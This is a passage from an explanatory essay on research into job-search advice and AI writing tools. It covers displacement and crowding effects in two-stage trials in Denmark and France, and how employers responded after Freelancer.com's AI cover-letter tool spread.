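In a second experiment, the same researchers asked 401 recruiters to judge some of these letters. The recruiters did no better than chance at telling which students had used ChatGPT. When the researchers told them who had used it, they rated the best letters written without it more highly, though average ratings didn't change. But when the researchers had ChatGPT grade the letters, it consistently gave higher scores to those it had helped write, so an applicant's gain may depend on whether a person or a model screens the letters.

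In *AI maakt solliciteren makkelijker, maar matching moeilijker* ("AI makes applying easier, but matching harder"), Wicker, Zaccaria and colleagues (2026) conclude from these experiments that it is entirely rational for one applicant to use AI because others do, but that employers are worse informed when everyone does. They estimate that this lowers the total value of matches between workers and firms by about 1%, although the paper itself gives a loss of up to 0.8%. The estimate comes from a model they fitted to the experiments, not from observed hiring decisions.

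Cowgill and colleagues, in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, tested more directly whether evaluators lose information. The 4–9% loss of accuracy that Columbia Business School reported comes from these experiments. In 2023, they paid 343 people to write pitches for a job or a start-up, some in a field where they had experience and some in a field where they had none. A data scientist, for example, would apply for both a data science job and a consulting job. Each person wrote a pitch unaided and could then improve it with ChatGPT. The researchers showed the pitches to 801 people with experience of hiring or investing, told them which writers had been able to use ChatGPT, and asked how likely each writer was to have worked in the field.

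The pitches got slightly better ratings with ChatGPT, 2.91 out of five instead of 2.83, but the evaluators put the average chance that a writer had relevant experience at 45% in both cases. They knew about the ChatGPT help and apparently discounted the extra polish. Something similar might happen at full adoption, when every employer assumes that every applicant has used AI. The letters would improve, but applicants as a group would look no more capable. This is only weak evidence for that outcome, because the evaluators saw a labeled mix of assisted and unassisted pitches, while real employers have to guess.

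Evaluators also found it harder to tell experienced writers from inexperienced ones, and they were willing to pay about $2 more per pitch for a background check or market research. Their uncertainty rose by about 4% and one measure of their errors rose by about 9%, but the plain average of their squared errors rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which could be chance.

Evaluators became more accurate, on at least one measure, at judging writers from countries where English isn't the main language. In this group, ChatGPT improved experienced writers' pitches more than inexperienced writers'. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that someone who has worked in an industry knows enough of its English vocabulary to guide ChatGPT well, even if their general English is poor.

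This may help explain why the résumé experiment had such encouraging results. More than 80% of its jobseekers lived in countries where English isn't the native language, and their résumés had nearly three times as many errors per word as the Dutch students' letters, so there was more confusion to clear up. *Labor market signals* points out that the experiment also took place before ChatGPT existed, when employers still took applications at face value. Employers can't discount for a tool they don't know about, so an individual trial of a new tool may record a gain that depends partly on their ignorance. Cui and colleagues needed data from before and after a tool's launch on Freelancer.com to see employers adjust.

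### Advice about where to look and how to live

Advice about which jobs to look for doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't have to change how an applicant looks to an employer. Belot, Kircher and Muller (2022), in *Do the Long-Term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice*, tested such advice in Greater Manchester in 2019, on a job-search site for people employers rarely hire. Participants had been out of work for more than five years on average, and over half had a disability. When advised participants chose an occupation to search for, the site suggested up to ten others that needed similar skills or that people in the chosen occupation often moved into. It also offered a standard list of 18 occupations that had many vacancies and required no qualifications.

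After ten months, 16% of the unadvised group had found a job lasting at least six months. Among the 800 people who used the site to search, the advice raised that share by about 3 to 5 percentage points. This is a large effect for something that costs almost nothing per person, but it is uncertain. It was significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually apply, and wasn't significant when Belot and colleagues included the roughly 600 people who registered but never searched on the site. People who had been unemployed for more than 18 months seemed to benefit most.

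About half of the stable jobs participants found were in the 18 occupations on the standard list, and the share was higher among advised people. A shared list does little harm when about 500 people can see it. If every job seeker in Manchester received it, they might crowd into the same occupations, though the large number of vacancies would leave room for some.

Belot and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether an extra job for one of their participants meant one fewer for somebody else. They argue that the advice could be worthwhile even if it did, because a recently unemployed person usually finds another job fairly soon, while someone who has been out of work for years may not. A count of hires would miss this benefit. But the next job that the displaced person finds may also come at someone's expense, which weakens the argument.

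Shared AI advice can erase positional gains only if many people follow it, and most seem to. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK government's AI Security Institute with 2,302 British adults. Most of them talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed its advice, including about 65% of those who had discussed their career. In the hobby group, where the chatbot also made suggestions, 59.5% said they had followed them. People followed advice that was difficult to carry out or hard to reverse about as often as other advice.

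Following the advice did little for participants' well-being. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a personal problem had slightly lower well-being than the hobby group, and by the follow-up the two groups did not differ. Both groups used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. Luettgau and colleagues also relied on participants' own accounts of what they had done, and some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

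Well-being is a poor outcome for studying positional gains. The participants lived all over the country and were hardly competing with one another, and the researchers didn't measure whether anyone who followed career advice got a job or a raise. The rate at which people followed the advice is more useful. If about two in three people act on career advice from a chatbot, giving the same tip to a million people could send several hundred thousand of them after the same jobs.

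### When the two groups compete

As in the draw for ten jobs, the gap between advised and unadvised people in an individual trial can include a loss to the unadvised. Written out, the gap is:

Y(1,*p*) − Y(0,*p*) = [Y(1,*p*) − Y(0,0)] + [Y(0,0) − Y(0,*p*)]

The left-hand bracket is the gain to advised people, and the right-hand bracket is the loss to unadvised people. Wiles and colleagues note in their conclusion that the jobseekers with and without writing help "compete in the same market", so the gap in their experiment could include such a loss.

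The gap there was 0.25 percentage points, or about 240 extra hires among the 97,479 people with writing help. The table lists three possible sources for these hires, and the experiment would have produced the same data in each case.

| Source of the extra hires | Change for newcomers with help | Change for newcomers without help | Change for established freelancers | Gap in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
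| Posts that would have stayed empty | +0.25 points | None | None | 0.25 points |
| The newcomers without help | +0.12 points | −0.12 points | None | 0.25 points |
| Established freelancers | +0.25 points | None | About 240 fewer hires | 0.25 points |

If the extra jobs would otherwise have gone unfilled, much of the gain could survive when everyone has the software. If they would otherwise have gone to unassisted newcomers, half of the reported benefit was harm to the comparison group, and the rest would vanish once everyone had the software. If they would otherwise have gone to established freelancers, newcomers would keep their gain only until those freelancers started using the software too. Employers' ratings can't show which of these happened, because an employer may be equally happy with a worker who took the job from someone just as good.

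A smaller trial reduces the error but doesn't show what happens when millions receive the same advice. Belot and colleagues advised so few people in the Manchester labour market that their unadvised participants can hardly have lost anything. The difference between the advised and unadvised participants should therefore be close to the gain from advice when few people receive it. Any loss to other people was spread across thousands of job seekers outside the study, too thinly for anyone to notice.

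The subtraction can also hide a benefit. When 300 of the 800 office seekers in the earlier example moved to elderly care, those who moved and those who stayed ended up with the same chance of a job. A researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that the tip was useless, though it had raised the chances of both by almost 14 percentage points. The researcher would also miss the loss to people who were already looking for care work. To detect either effect, the researcher would have to compare the town with similar towns where fewer people had received the tip.

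## Trials that vary how many people in a place are advised

A two-stage trial builds that comparison between towns into the experiment. Researchers first randomly assign each area a share of people to advise, usually setting it at zero in some areas. Then they randomly choose which people in each area get the advice. The second step alone would be an individual trial repeated in many places. The first step lets researchers see how both advised and unadvised people fare when more of their rivals have the advice.

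### Why researchers randomize areas as well as people

In the earlier draw for ten jobs, an individual trial in a town where half the applicants had the advice would measure a benefit of 6.7 percentage points. If researchers also ran the draw in similar towns where nobody had the advice, they would see that only half of this benefit was a gain to advised applicants and the rest was displacement of unadvised ones.

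With enough towns and enough different shares, researchers can make four comparisons:

| Who the researchers compare | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| Advised and unadvised people in the same area | The gap that an individual trial would report |
| Unadvised people in an area with advice, and people in areas without any | Displacement, or a benefit if the unadvised do better |
| Advised people in a high-share area, and advised people in a low-share area | Losses that advised people cause one another |
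| Advised people in an area, and people in areas without any | The gain left to the advised at that share |

Researchers have to randomize the share of people advised in each place. If employment offices helped the largest share of job seekers where jobs were scarcest, people in those areas would do badly anyway, and a researcher might blame the help. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) points out that earlier studies of displacement had this weakness, even when they randomly chose whom to help within each place.

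The areas also have to be fairly separate. If people in a town without advice lose jobs to advised people from the next town, their outcomes are a poor guide to what would have happened without the advice. Researchers who used that town for comparison would underestimate the harm.

### A dashboard for unemployed people in Denmark

In *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023) ran a two-stage trial with all 92,098 people in Denmark who were receiving unemployment insurance benefits on 17 March 2019. Recipients must log in to the national job site, Jobnet, at least once a week. The researchers controlled two information cards on each person's main page.

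One card showed how many vacancies there were within 50 kilometres in the occupations the person had listed in a search profile. Another card suggested up to three other occupations. To choose them, the researchers looked at which jobs unemployed Danes had moved into between 2013 and 2016, and listed the five most common moves for each occupation. They also took account of current vacancies and educational requirements, so that the card wouldn't suggest jobs out of reach. A canteen manager, for example, might see chef de cuisine, kitchen staff and chef.

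Some people saw the vacancy count, some the suggested occupations, and some both. People who got no advice saw a video about the site and a link to their own search profile.

Denmark has 98 municipalities, and the researchers assigned each of them to one of three shares:

| Share advised | Municipalities | Job seekers living there |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10,100 |
| 60% | 44 | 45,232 |
| 90% | 44 | 36,766 |

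Within the last two groups, an advised person was equally likely to get each of the three versions. Because people also look for work across municipal borders, Altmann and colleagues calculated each person's local share using all the job seekers in that person's municipality and neighboring ones. It ranged from 10% to 91% and averaged 66%.

### Large gains that a simple comparison hid

When the researchers ignored the share of people advised in each place and compared all advised people with all unadvised people, the advice seemed to do little. None of the three versions made people detectably more likely to find a job within a year. The vacancy count raised earnings over the year by 1.9% and working hours by 2.2%. The suggested occupations raised earnings by 2.4% in the first six months, but by the end of the year the difference was small enough to be due to chance. People who saw both cards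 had no clear gain.

The results varied greatly with the share of an area's job seekers who had advice. Where no more than half had it, either card alone raised working hours by about 9.5% and earnings by about 8.5%, while seeing both cards raised hours by 6.6% and earnings by 7.8%. Where more than three quarters had advice, none of the versions helped.

The table shows differences in earnings over 12 months, in Danish kroner, compared with the earnings of unadvised people in the low-share areas. The figures are calculated from the researchers' estimates. Average earnings in the whole sample were 146,214 kroner, or about €19,600.

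| Local share advised | Unadvised | Suggested occupations | Vacancy count | Both cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | 0 | +12,746 | +12,374 | +11,415 |
| 50–75% | +3,293 | +4,506 | +6,278 | +3,356 |
| Over 75% | +2,993 | +979 | +2,260 | +2,126 |

In the high-share areas, advised people earned about as much as unadvised people. The advantage disappeared mostly because advised people did worse there than in low-share areas. If the advice had caused displacement, unadvised people should also have done worse where more people were advised, but they did slightly better.

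In a shorter summary for IZA World of Labor, a labour economics website, the same researchers say only that hours and earnings rose by "more than 5%" in the low-share areas. The higher figures come from the paper, which also gives the margins of error.

### The regression behind the result

Sorting areas into three groups throws away information, since a local share of 51% counts the same as one of 74%. Altmann and colleagues therefore also fitted straight lines through all the local shares, using the regression

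*Y* = α*D* + γ*TI* + δ(*D* × *TI*) + β*X* + ε

*Y* is a person's outcome, such as earnings over the year. *D* is 1 if the person has the advice and 0 if not. *TI*, or treatment intensity, is the share of people in the area who are advised, from 0 to 1. *X* stands for background characteristics such as age, education and past earnings, and ε stands for everything the regression leaves out.

For people who saw the suggested occupations, the estimates for earnings were:

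| Coefficient | Estimate (kroner) | Standard error | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 18,412 | 4,290 | Gain from the advice when nobody else has it |
| γ | 7,915 | 4,518 | Change for unadvised people as the local share goes from 0 to 1 |
| δ | −26,198 | 6,883 | How much the gap between advised and unadvised changes over the same range |

The standard error measures how much an estimate might vary by chance. An estimate more than about twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance alone, so the estimates of α and δ are fairly secure, but the estimate of γ is not.

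The first person in an area to get the advice would earn 18,412 kroner more, a gain of 12.6%. Each 10-point rise in the local share of people advised raises unadvised people's earnings by about 790 kroner and lowers advised people's by about 1,830. The change for advised people is the sum of γ and δ, because the effect on everyone in the area applies to them too. At full adoption, advised people would earn only 129 kroner more than people in a place with no advice.

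By these estimates, the gap between advised and unadvised people is 18,412 − 26,198 × *TI*, which falls to zero at a local share of 70%. At the average share of 66% it is only about 1,100 kroner, which is why the simple comparison found so little. For the vacancy count, where α is 21,067 and δ is −27,895, the same calculation gives a gap of about 2,660 kroner, close to the 2,684 that the simple comparison found.

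Advice can have an effect even when the gap between the advised and the unadvised is zero. According to the fitted lines, at a local share of 70% both groups earn about 5,600 kroner more than they would in a place without advice. The advised keep part of their gain, and the unadvised benefit because some of their rivals have gone elsewhere. Something similar happened in the example of office seekers who moved to care work.

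The coefficients also imply that job seekers as a group gain most when about half of them have the advice. The average gain across advised and unadvised people is then about 6,600 kroner, and it shrinks to almost nothing when everyone has the advice. This peak depends on the benefit to unadvised people, which is the least certain part of the estimates. That uncertainty doesn't affect the conclusion in Altmann and colleagues' slides from August 2023 that a full roll-out could not improve the prospects of all unemployed people in this setting, and that policymakers would have to choose whom to help.

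Their data give some idea of whom to choose. In low-share areas, suggested occupations raised earnings by about 17,900 kroner for people whose own occupations had few vacancies per job seeker, but by only 1,700 for people whose occupations had many. The vacancy count raised earnings by about 19,700 kroner for people who had been out of work for longer, but by only 2,500 for the more recently unemployed. The first result makes sense if the card mainly helped people leave crowded occupations.

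### Did the advised really crowd one another?

Altmann and colleagues think that advised people lost their advantage because they applied for the same jobs. They tested this by counting applications per vacancy in each occupation, using the applications that benefit recipients have to register on Jobnet.

When hardly anyone else in a place had advice, people who saw suggested occupations applied to ones with about half as many applications per vacancy as those that unadvised people chose. When nearly everyone there had advice, they faced about 50% more applications per vacancy than unadvised people did.

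Most of that reversal, however, comes from the unadvised. As the local share rises from zero to 100%, applications per vacancy fall by about 60% in the occupations that unadvised people choose. They rise by only about 20% in the occupations that advised people choose, and that increase could be due to chance. Earnings show the opposite pattern, with a large loss for the advised and a small gain for everyone else. The applications are therefore good evidence that the two groups diverged in the occupations they chose, but they don't explain the size of the loss to the advised.

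The change in behaviour was also small for a 12.6% gain in earnings. Averaged over all areas, people who saw the suggestions sent 27.1% of their applications to the suggested kinds of occupation, compared with 26.5% for people who did not, or about one extra application in 160. It is hard to see how so few applications could raise anyone's earnings that much, even if nobody else had the advice. But the advised did apply to occupations that had started out with 8% more vacancies per job seeker, so they must also have made better choices in ways that the share of applications going to suggested occupations does not show. The records may also leave out much of their search, because people have to register only about two applications a week.

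The other main doubt is whether the areas already differed before the trial. To check, the researchers looked at people who had been unemployed in March 2018, a year before the dashboard cards existed. The trial could not have affected these people, so their earnings should have been unrelated to the local shares the researchers later drew. Their earnings were 6,709 kroner lower at a local share of 100% than at zero, but with a standard error of 7,304, this difference could easily be chance. Altmann and colleagues reasonably treat the result as a sign that the areas were similar.

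But the difference isn't small compared with the estimated effects. If the same difference existed in 2019, the spread of the advice cost advised people about 11,600 kroner, not 18,300, and benefited unadvised people by more than the regression estimate. The shrinking gap between the two groups is a more reliable result, because a weak local economy should hurt both.

### Job counselling in France

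Crépon and colleagues ran an earlier two-stage trial in France, in which the harm seems to have fallen on people who received no help. The programme paid private agencies to counsel graduates under 30 who had been unemployed or underemployed for at least six months. Each graduate met a dedicated caseworker at least once a week, and an agency earned most of its fee only if its client found a lasting job.

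The researchers sorted 235 local job markets into 47 groups of five similar places. Within each group, they randomly assigned each place a different share of eligible graduates to be offered counselling: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Agencies could offer counselling only to graduates whom the researchers had picked. Many graduates had found work before the offer reached them, so the main results cover the 11,806 who did not report having a job at the start. About 43% of the unemployed graduates who got an offer took it up.

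After eight months, graduates offered the programme were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than graduates in the same places who were not offered it. But those without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have such a job than graduates in places with no programme. Compared with graduates in places with no programme, those who got the offer therefore gained only 0.4 points. Most of the 2.5-point benefit that a trial comparing individuals within the same places would have reported was harm to the comparison group.

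The 2.1-point loss was significant only at the 10% level. For fixed-term contracts of more than six months, the jobs the programme affected most, the loss was 1.3 points and could have been chance. It was clear for men but not for women, a difference the researchers had not expected and could not explain. The losses were largest where theory predicts them, which strengthens the case for displacement. In occupations where graduates competed mainly with other eligible graduates, the loss of fixed-term contracts was about three times as large as in the whole sample. Losses were also larger in regions with high unemployment after the 2008 recession began, when more people were competing for each vacancy.

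Any benefit was also brief. After twelve months, graduates who received the offer were no more likely to have a job than the others, according to J-PAL, a research centre that summarizes trials for policymakers. Crépon and colleagues concluded in the version published in 2013 that the programme had "very little net benefits".

### Searching harder and searching in the same places

Job-search help in France displaced job seekers who didn't receive it, and in Denmark it apparently led the people who were advised to crowd each other out. The most likely reason for the difference is that the French counsellors got people to search harder, while the Danish cards changed where people searched.

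Crépon and colleagues found that their programme gave people more meetings with advisers and more help with their résumés, but did not put them in touch with more employers. They suspect that it worked mainly by keeping people motivated. If a graduate sends twice as many applications to the same employers, other applicants are less likely to get an offer, whether or not they have a caseworker. This is much like a draw for ten jobs in which advice gives a person an extra ticket.

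When a Danish job seeker switches from canteen work to restaurant kitchens, competition for jobs falls for the canteen managers left behind and rises in the kitchens. If every canteen manager nearby has seen suggestions from the same list of five occupations, many of the new rivals in the kitchens will be other people who followed the advice. Altmann and colleagues warn that this may be a basic problem with personalized job advice, because people with similar profiles get similar suggestions.

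The explanation fits the suggested occupations better than the vacancy count, which did just as badly in high-share areas. The vacancy card led people to concentrate on occupations they had already chosen. They may still have crowded into the ones for which it showed the most vacancies, but the researchers' data can't confirm this.

The French trial was also poorly suited to detecting crowding among the advised. Eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers on average, so even where all of them were offered the programme, four out of five young job seekers were not. Graduates in those places were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long fixed-term contract than graduates in places with no programme, which shows no sign of crowding. Raising the share of eligible graduates offered the programme from 25% to 75% raised the share of all young job seekers with an offer by less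 than 10 points. This small increase is probably why the researchers could not tell whether displacement grew as the programme spread.

Displacement and crowding bias an individual trial in opposite directions. Displacement lowers the comparison group's results, which makes advice look better than it is. Crowding lowers the results of the advised people themselves, so the trial understates how much the first few would gain. In France, the gap between the groups was 2.5 points, but the gain was 0.4. In Denmark, the simple comparison showed that the vacancy count raised earnings by 1.9%, but the regression suggests that it would have raised them by 14.4% for someone who was almost alone in seeing it.

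### An earlier Danish programme

A different Danish programme gave more intensive help and, like the French one, seems to have hurt those who didn't get it. *Estimating Equilibrium Effects of Job Search Assistance* (Gautier, Muller and colleagues, 2018) examines an experiment in two counties, Storstrøm and South Jutland, that covered people who became unemployed between November 2005 and February 2006. Those born in the first half of a month had to attend a two-week job-search course and then meet a caseworker every week or two. Those born later in the month got the usual help, including a meeting every three months.

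Earlier evaluations had found that the programme made participants about 30% quicker to find work. Part of this was a threat effect, in which some people took jobs to avoid the course and the meetings. Gautier and colleagues then compared the people born later in the month with unemployed people in the rest of Denmark. Those born later in the month got jobs more slowly once the experiment began.

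Both counties had volunteered, so this was not a two-stage trial. The researchers could adjust for differences between counties only by using how quickly people in each had found work before the experiment. They had to assume that, without the programme, job finding would have changed in the same way everywhere. A local factory closure during the experiment would look just like displacement, and with only two counties such events are unlikely to average out.

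Researchers also disagreed about what share of jobseekers in these counties received the help. One earlier evaluation argued that displacement must be small, since participants never exceeded 8% of the unemployed. Gautier and colleagues estimated that by the end of the experiment participants were closer to 30% of the people competing for jobs, because the long-term unemployed find work so rarely. The share advised therefore depends on whom researchers count as competitors.

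No county came near full adoption, so Gautier and colleagues built a model of the job market and chose its parameters to match the experiment. In the model, extending the programme to everyone raises unemployment by about half a percentage point and lowers welfare, although this expansion looks worthwhile in a standard cost-benefit calculation based on the individual comparison. Employers in the model can respond to keener job seekers by opening more vacancies, and there was weak evidence that employers in the two counties had done so, but the response wasn't large enough to offset the extra competition.

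### Business training that enlarged the market

Helping some people doesn't always hurt their competitors. *Growing Markets through Business Training for Female Entrepreneurs* (David McKenzie and Susana Puerto, 2021) reports a two-stage trial in Kenya. The researchers first chose markets at random, then offered training to some of the women who ran businesses there. Three years later, the trained women had higher sales and profits than women in markets without training. Untrained women in the trained women's markets had not lost sales.

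The researchers found that the markets as a whole had grown, with more customers and more sales. Trained owners had introduced new products and treated customers better, which seems to have brought in people who would otherwise have shopped elsewhere or bought less. Capacity had expanded, in the sense used earlier for gains that survive. Job seekers can't create vacancies in this way by writing better applications.

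Some of the new customers may have come from markets outside the study, and traders there would then have lost business that nobody recorded. Even so, the trial shows that a two-stage design doesn't automatically produce evidence of displacement. It also suggests that advice on running a business may keep its value better than advice on getting hired when many people receive it.

### Few places, open borders and a simple tool

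The Danish trial is the most direct evidence on what happens when job advice spreads, but its largest gains depend on a small part of the country. In every municipality with any advice, at least 60% of job seekers were advised, so a local share below 50% could arise only in or beside one of the ten municipalities with none. Only 10,746 people lived in these low-share areas, including the residents of the ten municipalities, who got no advice. A few unusual towns could have made the gains look larger or smaller than they were. The low-share areas did differ in who was looking for work, as 16% of their job seekers had a migration background, compared with 25% where the share was between 50% and 75%.

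All local shares were between 10% and 91%, so the estimated effects of being the only person with advice, and of everyone having it, assume that the fitted line stays straight beyond that range. The grouped results show no sharp bend, but they are too coarse to rule one out.

Even where the share advised was highest, job seekers did not all get the same advice. In a municipality with 90% advised, only 60% of all job seekers saw suggested occupations, and half of those also saw a vacancy count. The suggestions broadened people's search, while the vacancy counts narrowed it. If they had all seen only the suggestions, crowding might have been worse.

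The local share also measures only roughly who competes with whom. It treats everyone in neighbouring municipalities as a rival and everyone farther away as irrelevant, though some people commute a long way and a canteen manager hardly competes with a surgeon who lives nearby. Such errors usually obscure how outcomes change with the share, so the true losses from wide adoption could be larger than the estimates.

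Altmann and colleagues followed people for 12 months, stopping just before Denmark's first Covid lockdown in March 2020. That is long enough for people to find jobs, but perhaps not for employers to create them. If a steady supply of applicants led restaurants to expand, some of the gain might return in later years. When the researchers looked at applications over the whole year instead of the first four weeks, the differences in competition were smaller, possibly because job seekers had noticed the crowding and begun to apply elsewhere.

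None of these programmes used generative AI. The Danish cards gave everyone with the same occupation suggestions from the same short list, and people saw them every time they logged in. A chatbot can ask about someone's health, savings and willingness to move, which might spread people over a wider range of jobs. It can also reach people who aren't unemployed and would never visit a government job site, so many more of a person's rivals would have advice. The crowding it causes would depend on whether its answers vary more than a list of five occupations.

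A newer trial may at least improve the evidence on low shares. Mahlstedt, Sebald and Simon (2024), in *The more, the better?*, registered a plan to test several kinds of advice on the Danish dashboard between June 2024 and June 2025, starting with about 80,000 job seekers. They assigned each of the 98 municipalities a share of 30% or 75%, which should put far more advised people in low-share areas than the first trial did. The registration, last updated in December 2024, contains no results. Every municipality in the plan receives some advice, so the researchers can measure how the gain changes between the two shares, but not how either group compares with people in a place where nobody is advised.

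## Job applications after AI writing tools spread

In April 2023, Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short remote jobs, gave thousands of its workers the same AI writing tool without warning. The company didn't choose them at random, so the launch is weaker evidence than a two-stage trial. But those workers sent most of the applications on the site, and the company's records show how employers across the market responded.

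### A cover letter in one click

The tool, called the AI Bid Writer, used a job post and a worker's profile to write a cover letter. It came free with membership plans that cost $8.95 a month or more, and employers couldn't see who had used it. In the November 2026 version of their paper, Cui and colleagues examine 5.8 million applications for about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing, from three months before the launch to five months after. The average job received 51 applications. Workers with access to the tool sent 85% of all applications. About two thirds of those workers tried it, and it wrote about one in six of the letters that employers received after the launch.

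The researchers scored how well each letter was tailored, from 0 to 1, by comparing its words with those of the job post. For a job that involved adding a scrolling section to a website, one of the tool's letters scored 0.541 and a generic letter about the worker's experience scored 0.001. But the measure was crude, and a hasty note that ended "Plz chat now bro!" scored 0.339, almost as high as another of the tool's letters. Even so, the scores predicted hiring. Before the launch, a letter one standard deviation more tailored than another for the same job was 17% more likely to win it, or about 9% more likely after the researchers allowed for differences between workers.

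To estimate how access affected workers, the researchers used a difference-in-differences design, subtracting the change in outcomes among 14,395 workers without the tool from the change among 3,853 workers with it. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends, which is uncertain here. Workers with access had been sending 19 applications in a typical active week, compared with two for those without. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 five weeks before the tool's launch, and the researchers had to assume that its effects had settled within a month.

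Access to the tool clearly improved tailoring, especially for workers who had previously sent generic letters. It also seemed to increase callbacks, which the researchers define as private chats that an employer starts with an applicant. The chance of a callback rose by 0.38 percentage points from 7.37%, an increase of 5.2%. But this estimate is fragile. It doubles without the researchers' adjustment for GPT-4, and even a small departure from parallel trends could explain it.

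The change in how employers treated letters is much clearer. Before the launch, a letter that scored 0.3 for tailoring was about 0.73 points more likely to get a callback than one that scored 0.1. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.35 points, a fall of 52%. The link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Employers adjusted within the first month, and those who had hired on the site before adjusted most.

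The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool, which suggests that employers may have recognized some of them. The link also weakened by 36% for letters written without the tool. Some of those workers may have used ChatGPT, but anyone who still tailored letters by hand got less in return for the same work.

Employers gave more weight to work histories instead. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarizes past jobs and reviews on the site, grew 22% stronger. Cui and colleagues found no detectable change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or finished work, or in the pay workers asked for and received.

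### Why an advantage for some added no jobs

A gain in callbacks and an unchanged number of hires are what we would expect if the tool's benefit was positional. The difference-in-differences estimate measures the gap between workers with and without access after the tool has spread. If *p* is the share of the market with access, and the two groups would otherwise have fared alike, the calculation is:

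[Y(1,*p*) − Y(0,0)] − [Y(0,*p*) − Y(0,0)] = Y(1,*p*) − Y(0,*p*)

The starting point, Y(0,0), cancels out, leaving the same gap that an individual trial measures. Cui and colleagues similarly note in an appendix that their estimate leaves out any effect of the tool that both groups shared.

Workers with access sent 85% of applications, so if the gap really was 0.38 percentage points and total callbacks stayed the same, their chance of a callback would have risen only from 7.37% to 7.43%, while everyone else's would have fallen to 7.05%. Most of the 5.2% advantage would then come from workers without access losing callbacks. The assumption about total callbacks is plausible but unproven, since the researchers report how many jobs led to at least one interview, not how many people each employer contacted.

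The benefit of using the tool when few others did is hard to estimate, because so many workers got it on the same day. In earlier hiring records, each standard deviation of tailoring in a letter was associated with a 9% better chance of winning a job, and using the tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations. As a rough guess, the first person to use it might therefore have improved her chance by about 12%, if employers had treated her letter like any other well-tailored one. Once the tool had spread, better tailoring was no longer associated with more offers.

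That guess assumes that tailoring itself won people jobs. Workers may instead have tailored their letters most carefully for jobs that suited them, in which case the early advantage would have been smaller. The callback estimate is also weak enough that the tool may never have helped its users get hired. The evidence against an absolute gain is stronger, but it covers only five months and lacks a similar marketplace for comparison.

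### Who gets hired when letters stop being informative

The number of hires can stay the same while different people get the jobs. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tried to work out who would win and lose, using Freelancer.com's records of about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to score the cover letters on nine questions, such as whether the worker had clearly read the job post. They also measured the time between opening a post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

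In that earlier period, workers who spent longer on their applications wrote more tailored letters and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers seem to have understood this. A letter one standard deviation better improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as asking for $26 less, in a market where most bids were between $30 and $250. By spring and summer 2024, the same improvement was worth only about $15, and better letters no longer predicted better work.

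Among cover letters written with the site's AI tool, those that took longer scored lower for tailoring, so the score had become a poor guide to effort. Cui and colleagues found that workers submitted more than three quarters of the tool's letters within a minute. But those who spent about three minutes longer editing were 0.29 percentage points more likely to get the job, compared with an average chance of only 0.44%. They may have taken more care over jobs that suited them, so the extra editing didn't necessarily cause the difference.

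None of these records show how able the hired workers were, so Galdin and Silbert built a structural model. Such a model describes the choices that people make, uses data to estimate what lies behind those choices, and then predicts what they would do under different conditions. Here each worker has an ability *a* and a cost *c*, the lowest payment she would accept for the job. She chooses a bid *b* and an amount of effort *e* to maximize

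*P*(*b*,*e*) × (*b* − *c*) − *e*²/(2exp(*a*))

*P* is her chance of being hired, so the first part is her expected profit from the job. The second part is the cost of writing the application, which is lower for more able workers, as in Spence's theory.

The researchers estimated *P* from past hiring decisions and used it to infer each worker's cost and ability. Suppose a worker bids $150, and each extra dollar would lower her chance of being hired by 1%. If $150 is her best bid, her profit from the job must be $100, because an extra dollar exactly offsets a 1% lower chance of being hired only at that profit. Her cost is therefore $50. The researchers infer her ability from her effort in a similar way. If she spends longer on her application than someone with the same potential profit and the same benefit from extra effort, they infer that she finds effort easier and is more able.

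They then estimated how employers judged ability from letters and how much employers would pay for that ability. They also simulated a market where letters carry no information because anyone can produce a perfect one for nothing, so employers see only bids and background details such as reputation and country.

Employers in the simulation hire workers from the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able workers tend to have higher costs, so they struggle when they have to compete mainly on price. Average pay falls by 5%, while the share of jobs that lead to a hire drops only from 40.9% to 40.2%. Workers as a group end up 4% worse off, even though they no longer spend any effort on cover letters, so the absolute part of the gain is slightly negative.

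These findings rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| The value of a better letter fell from $26 to $15 | Hiring records before and after ChatGPT |
| Better letters stopped predicting five-star work | Ratings of hired workers before and after ChatGPT |
| Reputation and other background details explain only about 3% of differences in ability | Model fitted to records from before ChatGPT |
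| Employers hire the most able less often and the least able more often | Simulation with that model |
| Pay falls by 5% and hiring by 1.5% | Simulation with that model |

The 19% figure probably overstates what had happened by 2024. The simulation assumes that employers place no value on a better letter, but they still valued one more than half as much as they had before ChatGPT. The researchers also inferred ability from the time people spent on applications instead of observing it directly, and someone may apply carefully because she is conscientious or has few other options. The five-star ratings suggest that effort is related to the quality of a person's work, but they cover only people who were hired.

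Another uncertainty is how well work histories can replace letters. The 3% figure covers only the kind of ability that workers reveal through effort on their applications, so it may understate how useful work histories are. Employers in the model also value a good reputation for its own sake, and the researchers can't tell how much of that value reflects other skills. The share of jobs that workers completed fell by only about 1% between the two periods, which is some evidence that employers didn't start hiring much worse workers. However, AI may also have helped weaker programmers finish their work.

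Employers were turning to past work just as more applicants had none. Newcomers, who had never been hired, sent 13% of applications in Galdin and Silbert's sample before ChatGPT and 21% afterwards.

### More applications and more job posts

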